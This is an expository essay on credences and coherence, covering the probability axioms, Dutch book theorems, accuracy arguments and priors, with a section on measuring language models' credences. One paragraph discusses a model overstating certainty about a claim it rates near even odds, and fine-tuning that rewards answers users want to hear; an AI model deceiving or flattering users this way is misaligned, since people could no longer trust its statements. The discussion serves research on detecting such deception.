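# Coherence, credence and the question of what a language model believes

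## Credences, language models and four ways to read a number

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks it is slightly more likely than not to rain tomorrow has a credence of just over 0.5 that it will. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to describe how people reason and choose under uncertainty. AI researchers now also attribute them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can get such a number from a model in several ways. The results often differ, and nobody has settled which of them, if any, is the model's credence.

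### Belief, credence and the probability axioms

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. In an example from Schwarz's course text *Belief as Probability*, "It is 10°C in Edinburgh" and "It is 50°F in Edinburgh" describe the same state of the world.

In everyday talk, a person either believes a proposition or doesn't. Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also believes that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. Then she reads about new difficulties with reactor design and becomes less sure of fusion, though she still believes in it. The word "believes" doesn't express either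 difference in confidence, but credences do. Hers might be 0.99999 for the brakes and 0.9 for fusion, falling to 0.8 after the bad news.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, so it can vary from one person to the next. Relative frequency (the share of sixes in a long run of throws) and physical chance do not vary in this way, though they are also called probabilities and obey the same arithmetic. The probabilities a language model outputs also obey this arithmetic, but that alone does not make them degrees of belief.

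The arithmetic is based on three axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into their standard form in 1933. Cr(A) denotes the credence in A.

- Cr(A) lies between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.8 that the number 37 bus goes to the station is admissible.
  A credence of 1.2 is not.
- If A is logically necessary, Cr(A) = 1. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true in any weather.
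  A credence of 0.95 in it breaks the axiom.
- If A and B cannot both be true, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B). The temperature cannot be both 8°C and 12°C.
  Someone with credence 0.3 in the one and 0.2 in the other must have credence 0.5 that it is 8°C or 12°C.

Credences that obey all three axioms are coherent. The axioms also imply that Cr(not-A) = 1 − Cr(A). "A or not-A" is necessarily true, so its credence is 1, and because A and not-A exclude each other, their credences must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. These add up to 1.05, so a bettor could exploit the agent with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would prevent this, as would 0.02 and 0.98, so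 coherence alone doesn't determine how confident the agent should be.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a mathematical function computed by a neural network. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. After "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Users can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. Lowering it favours the most likely tokens even more, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

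The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the vectors and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's final vector determines the prediction. The vectors at every layer are the model's activations, and anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal parameters, the weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The target is the text, whether or not it is true, so a perfect predictor would give a popular error high probability wherever writers tend to repeat it. Fine-tuning then turns the predictor into an assistant. People rate alternative answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable.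 Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at producing answers that users want to hear, which is a reason for caution about a model's statements about its own confidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers also reward models for correct answers in mathematics or programming, where they can check them. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Those steps become part of the input, so the probabilities for the final answer depend on them, and a second run may reach its answer through different steps.

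### Four methods and one invented claim

A credence reading is the number that a particular method yields for a model and a proposition, whether or not that number is the model's credence. The claim "The town of Harnby received its charter before 1300" will serve as an example for the methods. The town, the model and the figures are invented.

The most direct method takes the number from the model's output. A researcher presents the claim, asks whether it is true or false, and looks up the probability of the token "true" (or "yes"). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called it P(True). Their models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, proposed an answer to a question and then assessed that answer. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, *Inside-Out* (2025) uses "A" for "correct" and "B" for the alternative,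 and divides the probability of "A" by the combined probability of the two letters. If the Harnby model puts 0.46 on "true", 0.04 on "false" and the remaining half on other tokens, the same calculation gives a reading of 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.04) = 0.92.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, test several principles for deriving a credence in a proposition from token probabilities, and find a problem with each. The probability of "yes" alone leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which also affirm the claim. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens includes these, but some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no fall short of 1. Dividing by the combined total, as in the calculation above, makes them sum to 1 but discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express attitudes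 to the claim. There is no obvious rule for merging 0.70 on "yes" and 0.12 on "probably" into one number. A token probability is therefore not by definition a credence, though it could still be good evidence of one.

Some researchers instead ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. When the answers are one token long and sampled at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary, the frequency of each answer converges on its token probability, so counting doesn't provide an independent number.

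Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured a related score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in a model's own answer. They held each answer fixed and varied the prompt before it. Their main test covered four sets of questions and five open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Changing the prompt also changed how the answers ranked, so no simple rescaling would make the two sets of scores match.

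A researcher can also ask the model to state a probability in words or digits, which is called a verbalized probability. Kim and Kang requested "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) listed ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0.0–0.1 to "Almost certain" for 0.9–1.0. The Harnby model answers 75%. Asking requires no access to the network, and Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that outsiders have no other measure for many widely used models. But the stated figure is made of sampled tokens, so a second request may produce a different one. A model could also produce sensible percentages by imitating how a well-informed person talks.

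A probe is a small separate classifier that takes a vector of the model's activations, without the text, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly train it on claims they already know to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. For the Harnby claim, the probe returns 0.60. Probes can pick up information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli on instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, in which probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60 to 80% of the time on questions where stated confidence did little better than chance. This doesn't establish whether the model itself uses that information.

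The remaining method infers credences from choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered nine models bets that gain r points if an event occurs and lose one point if it doesn't. An agent with credence p has an expected gain of pr − (1 − p) points, so if it cares only about expected points, it should accept when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). This threshold is one third at r = 2 and 5% at r = 19. A researcher can therefore vary r, find where the model switches from refusing to accepting, and convert that value of r into a credence. The Harnby model accepts when the possible gain exceeds the possible loss and refuses when it is smaller, so it switches at r = 1, which gives a credence of 0.50.

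A switch at r = 1 may not reflect a credence in the claim, because a model that ignored the claim and merely compared the stakes would also switch there, for this claim and every other. It is also unclear whether the stakes motivate a model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect its winnings and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decisions in two other forms, one stating the costs of false alarms and missed cases and the other giving an explicit probability threshold. The switching point shifted with the wording in weaker models but barely moved in the strongest.

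### Coherent readings that disagree

The researcher now repeats all four measurements on the negation, "The town of Harnby did not receive its charter before 1300."

| Method | Claim | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Verbalized probability | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Probe's output | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Odds at which choices switch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

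Every row is coherent, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one row to another. But the token probability for the claim and the betting figure for its negation, which come from different rows, add up to 1.42. The numbers don't show whether the model is incoherent or the two methods measure different things.

The gaps are wide enough to change decisions. A bet that gains one point if the claim is true and loses two if it is false is worth taking only at a credence above two thirds. An agent should therefore accept the bet if its credence is 0.92 or 0.75 and refuse it if its credence is 0.60 or 0.50.

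Readings taken from real models also differ, by amounts that depend on the methods and the models. Kumaran compared token probabilities with stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without a chain of thought. Depending on the model and the question set, token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62 to 80% of the time, and stated numerical confidence did so 51 to 68% of the time. Kumaran concludes that the two are not interchangeable. Smolin and Wilder found a closer fit between statements and choices. They inferred a single underlying degree of belief from many of a model's responses and used it to predict the model's other responses. In the best of their nine models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive success. In weak models it did much worse.

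The Harnby model's credence may be one of the four numbers. Alternatively, all four may be imperfect measurements of one underlying state, as a thermometer and a hand on the forehead both measure a fever. There may also be no such state, in which case the numbers are only useful statistics. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, current techniques may fail to track them.

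### What depends on the answer

Whether a speaker is lying or deceiving depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is mistaken, but someone who knows it is false is lying. Suppose a user asks about Harnby and the model replies that the town certainly had its charter by 1300. If the model's credence is 0.92, it has exaggerated slightly, but if its credence is 0.50, it has stated as fact something it considers as likely to be false as true. We can't tell which it has done until we decide which reading of its credence to trust. Herrmann and Levinstein report that many papers on measuring belief in models were written explicitly to help detect deception.

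This evidence dates quickly. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could recover a model's beliefs from its behaviour, partly because language models did not engage in long-term planning. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described software that lets models plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world, and listed products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Models from the same period can differ just as much. Smolin and Wilder gave the same prompts to Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.6 Terra and found clear framing effects in the first and almost none in the second. A finding about what "language models" believe is therefore of little use without naming the models tested.

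## The Dutch book theorem and what it shows

In a 1926 paper, *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's credences by the bets the person would accept. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published a similar idea in 1937. For example, someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow should regard 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and should be as willing to sell at that price as to buy. The buyer has a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60, so the expected gain is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

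Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. She considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket on rain and 0.50 a fair price for a ticket on no rain, so she pays 1.10 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out whatever the weather, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.10. Her two purchases form a Dutch book. Some people trace the name to the reputation of seventeenth-century Dutch merchants, an etymology that Hájek calls speculative in *Dutch Book Arguments*.

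### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example. If an agent's prices violate any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens. The proof takes the axioms one at a time, using tickets that pay 1.

A price above 1 is more than the ticket can return. At a price below 0, she would pay someone to take a ticket from her, and she might then have to pay out on it as well. If she prices a necessary truth at 0.95, a bettor buys that ticket from her and collects 1, so she loses 0.05.

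Additivity takes more steps to prove. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be her prices for tickets on A, on B and on "A or B".

| What happens | Tickets on A and on B, held together | Ticket on "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B is true | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Neither is true | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

The two columns of payouts are identical. If c is greater than a + b, a bettor sells her the ticket on "A or B" for c and buys the separate tickets from her for a + b. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses c − (a + b). If c is less than a + b, the bettor reverses the trades and she loses (a + b) − c. She avoids a sure loss from these trades only if c = a + b.

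This is a reason to obey the axioms only if coherent agents are less exploitable. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, notes that the proof needs only expected values. At coherent prices each bet has an expected value of zero, and expected values add up, so every package of bets also has an expected value of zero. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such package exists.

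Both theorems depend on which cases count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true but not a truth of logic. An agent could have credence 0.9 in it without breaking an axiom that covers only logical truths, but she would be certain to lose by selling tickets on it at that price. The converse theorem therefore holds only if the axioms and the definition of a sure loss use the same list of possibilities.

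### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed profit

A version of de Finetti's result starts by fixing that list. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use it to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. They divide the possible outcomes into atoms, the finest possibilities that the propositions in question distinguish. For rain and no rain there are two atoms. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in proposition i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if that proposition is true in atom j and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each proposition, positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. The profit the bettor can guarantee is

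L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in atom j, and the minimum is the profit in the atom that is worst for the bettor. The condition on the right caps the total stake at one unit, since otherwise the bettor could multiply any profit without limit. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

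If the agent's credences are 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor does best by selling the agent half a ticket on each proposition. The bettor collects 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whichever proposition is true, for a profit of 0.05.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that L is also the distance to the nearest coherent assignment, where distance means the largest change to any single number. The rain credences add up to 1.10. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives the coherent pair (0.55, 0.45). Any other coherent pair would require changing one number by more than 0.05. For instance, (0.6, 0.4) would require changing the second by 0.10.

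Suppose the coherent assignment nearest to the agent's credences is 0.05 away. If the bets were priced by that assignment, the bettor could not guarantee any profit. Switching to the agent's actual prices changes the cost of the bets by at most 0.05 per unit staked, so the guaranteed profit cannot exceed 0.05 per unit. The rest of the proof uses the minimax theorem to show that the bettor can always reach this limit.

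The same equality holds for three numbers in one of the incoherent forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected from language models. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a share's return would fall in each of two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 that it would fall in the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the combined figure. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes about 0.011 whatever the return is. Raising the two lower probabilities by that amount and reducing the highest by the same amount would make the forecast coherent.

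The measure is zero exactly when the numbers are coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that no further test of the same numbers could then show them to be incoherent. But very different assignments all score zero, including certainty that every share will rise by exactly 150%. The score also depends on which questions the researcher asks. A researcher who asks the agent only about rain gets the answer 0.6 and finds nothing wrong. Adding questions can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it.

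### From a sure loss to a defect in belief

The theorems are about prices. To reach a conclusion about rational credences, Hájek sets out the classic argument in four premises:

1. An agent's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set of bets, she is open to a sure loss.
4. An agent who is open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

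It follows that incoherent credences are irrational. The second premise is the Dutch book theorem, and the converse theorem shows that coherent agents are not vulnerable to a Dutch book. The dispute is about the other three premises.

Ramsey and de Finetti secured the first premise by defining credences in terms of betting preferences. But the price a person would pay for a bet can differ from her credence for many reasons. A ticket on a claim that nobody can ever check is worth little, however probable the claim is. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may gamble at odds that she would otherwise refuse. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, also attacks the definition. If a belief is defined by its causes and effects, those include its effects on other beliefs as well as on preferences. The axioms are interesting as norms only because a strong belief in P can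 fail to produce an equally strong belief in "P or Q". If a belief can fail to have that effect, it can also fail to produce the matching betting preferences.

Christensen instead proposes a weaker link between credences and bets. On his view, other things being equal, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of 2 to 1, even for someone who would never take it. Howson stays closer to de Finetti and measures a credence by the odds that the agent thinks give neither side an advantage. He admits that such exact odds rarely exist outside narrow betting situations, since most people could give only a range.

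Even the weaker link between credences and prices takes for granted part of what the argument is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with noticing that the usual calculation of a bet's expected value weights the loss by 1 − Cr(A). The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would then weight the loss on a rain ticket by 0.4 rather than 0.5. If she used her actual credences instead, her fair prices would be about 0.545 for rain and 0.455 for no rain. These add up to 1, so nobody could make a book against her.

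The third premise depends on the package principle, the assumption that a collection of bets is worth the sum of its bets' separate values. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes a man with two dollars who needs one for the bus but would prefer a six-dollar cab. He will risk a dollar to win six if a die lands on 5, and he will take the same bet on 6. He won't take both, because losing both would mean walking home. He can agree that the two bets together amount to one bet on "5 or 6" and still value the pair at less than the sum of their separate values. If the agent with the rain tickets values bets this way, she can turn down the package that would guarantee her a loss.

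Armendt replies that dollars are the wrong unit, because they leave out the value of the cab ride and the inconvenience of the walk. If the payouts measured everything the man cares about, the natural remaining reason to reject the package would be that combined losses matter more to him than separate ones. But then he should also want better odds when the stake on a single bet doubles, so the critic is really objecting to the first premise, which assumes that credences fix the odds whatever the stake. Armendt concedes that this reply doesn't cover packages worth more than the sum of their parts, though he finds convincing examples of these harder to construct.

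Hájek describes a case that changing the unit would not fix. He is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood. Hájek also warns that units of value are usually defined through a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some credences and utilities. That theorem would already supply an argument for coherent credences without a Dutch book.

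The fourth premise treats a practical weakness as a fault in reasoning. Most people never meet a bettor who wants to exploit them, and those who do can decline to bet. A penalty for holding a belief also doesn't show that the belief is defective. Christensen, as Hájek recounts, imagined a "Bayesian Thought Police" who torture people with incoherent credences. The victims would have a strong reason to become coherent, but that reason would have no bearing on whether their credences were any good.

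Hájek has also noted that incoherent credences can guarantee a gain as well as a loss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the "Czech Book Argument". If the agent sells the two rain tickets instead of buying them, she collects 1.10, pays out 1 and is certain to gain 0.10, so incoherence seems to be an advantage. Hájek solves this problem by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with credences 0.55 and 0.45 will then buy the tickets if a seller offers them at 0.50 and 0.40, and she also makes a certain profit. Since sure gains are available to all agents, incoherent agents differ only in being open to sure losses.

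The more ambitious reply is that the loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency in how the agent values things. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing". The two rain tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, which the agent values at 1 when someone offers it as cash and at 1.10 when someone offers it as tickets. Refusing to bet would save her money, but she would still value the same thing in two ways. Howson draws a similar conclusion from his definition. A set of bets that is certain to lose cannot consist entirely of fair bets, so an agent who thinks they are all fair has made an error she could discover before knowing whether it will rain.

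Christensen accepts that the Dutch book is a symptom, but he thinks that diagnoses like Armendt's, which blame inconsistent valuation, misidentify the defect. Someone with no preferences at all could be more confident in P than in "P or Q", and inconsistent valuation couldn't explain what is wrong with that person's beliefs. On Christensen's account, the credences themselves are defective because they sanction odds that anyone can recognize as faulty by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect may belong to the combination.

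That answer seems right. If an agent uses its credences to weigh options in the standard way, the Dutch book reveals a real inconsistency. It gives much less reason to criticize credences that aren't used this way.

### A book against changing one's mind

All the bets so far take place at one time. David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book, one spread over time, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis. It supports conditionalization, the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing else, her new credence in A should equal her earlier conditional credence in A given E. That conditional credence is Cr(A and E) / Cr(E).

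Suppose that an agent has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight and conditional credence 0.8 in rain if it does. She nevertheless plans to adopt a credence of only 0.6 in rain if she sees it fall. A simplified version of the book by Howson uses three bets:

- In the evening she pays 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. She gets a refund if the barometer does not fall.
- She also pays 0.10 for a ticket that pays 0.20 if the barometer falls.
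- If the barometer falls, the bettor buys the rain ticket back at her new price, 0.60.

If the barometer doesn't fall, she gets the 0.80 back and loses the 0.10 she paid for the second ticket. If it falls, she makes 0.10 on the second ticket and loses 0.20 on the first. Either way she loses 0.10, and whether it rains makes no difference because she no longer holds a ticket on it. In general, her loss is Cr(E) multiplied by the difference between her conditional credence and her planned one. If the planned credence is higher, the bettor reverses the bets.

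The bettor has to know the plan in advance to be sure of winning. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments (2013)* therefore states Lewis's conclusion as a norm about how an agent ought to plan to update. An agent who has made no plan and finds her credence at 0.6 in the morning has not violated that norm.

Howson doubts that the book shows an inconsistency even in a plan. He imagines someone who is certain of A today but suspects that a brain lesion will make her doubt it tomorrow. Let E be the proposition that her credence in A tomorrow will be 0.7. Because she is certain of A, her conditional credence in A given E is 1. But if E is true, her credence tomorrow will be 0.7, so a bettor can make Lewis's book against her even though her present beliefs are sensible. Howson thinks that accepting one set of odds today and another tomorrow is no more inconsistent than believing A today and its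 negation tomorrow.

Armendt and the philosopher Brian Skyrms reply, in passages that Christensen quotes, that the argument is aimed at the agent's strategy, which she holds at the same time as her present credences. This reply is persuasive in the barometer case, where the agent judges today that a fall would make rain 80% likely, but also intends today to treat rain as 60% likely if the barometer falls. It is less persuasive in the lesion case, because that person is predicting a malfunction, not adopting a policy. The diachronic Dutch book therefore counts against some plans for revising credences, but not against every departure from conditionalization.

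### Accuracy without bets

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce defended the same axioms without mentioning bets. His argument starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, meaning high in truths and low in falsehoods. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

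| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50) | 0.40² + 0.50² = 0.410 | 0.60² + 0.50² = 0.610 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The coherent pair does better in both cases, so it dominates the incoherent one. The agent can work this out without knowing anything about the weather.

The reason is geometrical. On a graph with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other, the truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The coherent pairs form the straight line between these points. An agent whose credences are off that line can get closer to both ends by moving perpendicularly to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the improvement is the square of the distance moved, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is the difference in both columns. The same reasoning works for any finite number of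 propositions.

Conversely, no other assignment of credences scores better than a coherent one in every possible case. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence. A coherent agent therefore expects her own credences to score better than any others. If another assignment beat them in every possible case, it would have a better expected score, which contradicts this.

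This argument avoids the objection about the Thought Police, because inaccuracy is a fault in a belief whether or not anyone is punished for it. It also applies to an agent with no preferences. But the argument depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If the score adds up the differences without squaring them, both pairs score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and no other pair beats (0.60, 0.50) in both cases. Joyce argued for conditions on a reasonable measure that exclude this one. Another reason to distrust this measure is that it rewards exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain would get the best expected score on that proposition by reporting 1.

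Dominance shows that the agent should change her credences, but not how. Suppose that her 0.6 for rain comes from an excellent forecast and her 0.5 for no rain from a careless guess. She should then move to (0.6, 0.4), although that pair scores 0.72 if it stays dry, which is worse than the 0.61 she started with. If she moved instead to the nearest coherent assignment, (0.55, 0.45), she would depart from the forecast to stay closer to the guess.

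## Why coherence does not single out one set of credences

An agent who wants to make her credences in rain and no rain coherent can choose any pair that adds up to 1. Which pair is right is both a normative question, about the credences she ought to have given the clouds and the barometer, and a descriptive one, about the credences she does have. The answers can differ, since the evidence may support a credence of 0.6 in rain while an anxious person is 0.9 sure of it. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, distinguished these questions. He took a probability to be "the effective personal belief of anyone", with no guarantee that it is the uniquely rational one.

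Someone who wants to know what a language model believes is asking the descriptive question. Coherence doesn't answer either.

### The geometry of coherent credences

The two propositions that it will rain tomorrow and that the morning train will be late together distinguish four atoms. A coherent agent gives each atom a credence of at least 0, and the four credences add up to 1. Her credence in anything else she can express with the two propositions is the sum of her credences in the atoms where it is true.

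With m atoms, she can choose m − 1 of the credences, as long as none is negative and their total is no more than 1. The last credence is 1 minus that total. The coherent assignments therefore fill a simplex of m − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two atoms, a triangle for three and a solid tetrahedron for four.

Each corner of the simplex represents certainty in a single atom, however absurd. Suppose one atom is that the train will be late because a dragon has eaten the driver, and an agent has credence 1 in it and 0 in all the others. She is safe from a Dutch book because she would break even if the dragon had eaten the driver. Every ticket she priced at 1 would pay 1, and every ticket she priced at 0 would pay nothing.

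Coherence does not single out one set of moderate credences either. Suppose the agent's credences in the four original atoms are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as in the first column below. The other two columns contain the same numbers in a different order.

| | Original | Late and on time exchanged | Rain and dry exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
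| Dry, train late | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *Credence in rain* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *Credence in a late train* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Credence in a late train if it rains* | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Four different numbers can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Reordering them makes none of them negative and doesn't change their total, and the credence in a compound proposition is still the sum of the credences in its atoms. All 24 assignments are therefore coherent, although the credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across them. Ten atoms with ten different credences would have 3,628,800 orders.

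The first two columns have the same credence for rain and the same credence for a train delay, but they differ on whether rain makes a delay more likely. A researcher who asked about the two propositions separately could not tell the columns apart. A parallel theorem limits what a probe can learn from consistency alone. Evidence about preferences adds another unknown, the agent's utilities.

### Updating on evidence

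Conditionalization doesn't remove this freedom. When the agent learns that it is raining, she sets her credences in both dry atoms to 0 and rescales her credences in the other two so they add up to 1. Her credence in a late train rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. An agent with the second column's credences follows the same procedure, and hers falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. Both have conditionalized correctly, and neither is open to Lewis's Dutch book. Any prior (the agent's credences before the evidence arrives) can be updated this way if it gives the evidence a credence above zero.

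Watching the agents update would distinguish the first column from the second, but the requirement to conditionalize would not, because it is the same for both.

Priors even determine whether an agent learns from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred black ravens and wonders whether the next one will be black. With just three ravens, each black or not, there are eight possible sequences, and one coherent prior gives each sequence a probability of 1/8. After two black ravens, the two remaining sequences are equally probable, so the credence that the third raven is black is still 1/2.

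Another prior gives 1/4 to each possible number of black ravens, from none to three, and divides that equally among the sequences with that number. "Black, black, black" gets the full 1/4, while "black, black, not black" gets 1/12 because it shares its quarter with two other sequences. After two black ravens, the credence that the third is black is 3/4. Swapping the credences of those two sequences lowers this credence to 1/4, so the agent expects the third raven not to be black. Philosophers call the question of which priors are acceptable the problem of the priors.

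### What further principles add

Subjective Bayesians, including de Finetti, accept every coherent prior. Others have proposed further principles to answer the normative question.

Regularity requires a credence above 0 in every logically consistent proposition. It rules out certainty about the dragon, but not a credence of 0.999. It removes the boundary of the simplex and leaves the whole interior, including all 24 arrangements of the rain and train credences. It also rules out some opinions that don't seem incoherent. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, has credence 0.1 that the bias lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Her credence is lower for narrower intervals, and it is 0 for a bias of exactly 0.5, which violates regularity.

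The Principal Principle connects credences with physical chances. If an agent supposes that a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads, and has no further information about the toss, her credence in heads on that supposition should be 0.4. This does rule out some relabellings, since exchanging heads and tails would make it 0.6. But it doesn't determine how probable the supposition is. Suppose she knows that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and it lands heads once. If her prior credence in 0.4 was 0.5, it becomes

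(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4.

If her prior credence was 0.9, the same calculation gives about 0.86.

The principle of indifference would fill in the missing number. It requires equal credences in propositions that the evidence supports equally, such as 1/6 for each face of an unfamiliar die. Equal credences in the atoms are also the only assignment that stays the same however the atoms are relabelled. But the possibilities can be divided up in several ways. The two original raven priors both assign equal credences, one to sequences and the other to numbers of black ravens.

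In a standard example, a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we divide the range of lengths into three equal intervals and give each the same credence, our credence that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres is 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres. If we instead divide that range into fifteen equal intervals and give each the same credence, our credence in the same proposition is 3/15, or 1/5, because a side between 1 and 2 centimetres means an area between 1 and 4 square centimetres.

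The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that the evidence cannot be neutral both between all the lengths and between all the areas, so one of those judgements must be mistaken. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for credences that do not depend on the choice of unit. For the square, the credence in an interval is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its ends. This credence is ln 2 / ln 4 = 1/2 when calculated from lengths and ln 4 / ln 16 = 1/2 when calculated from areas.

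This removes the contradiction in the square example, but only for someone who already thinks changes of unit are the relevant symmetry. De Finetti objected that an even distribution is as definite an opinion as any other. He remarked that not knowing the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His objection seems right about the square, because nothing in the description favours one measure over another, but it is weaker for the die, whose faces are alike.

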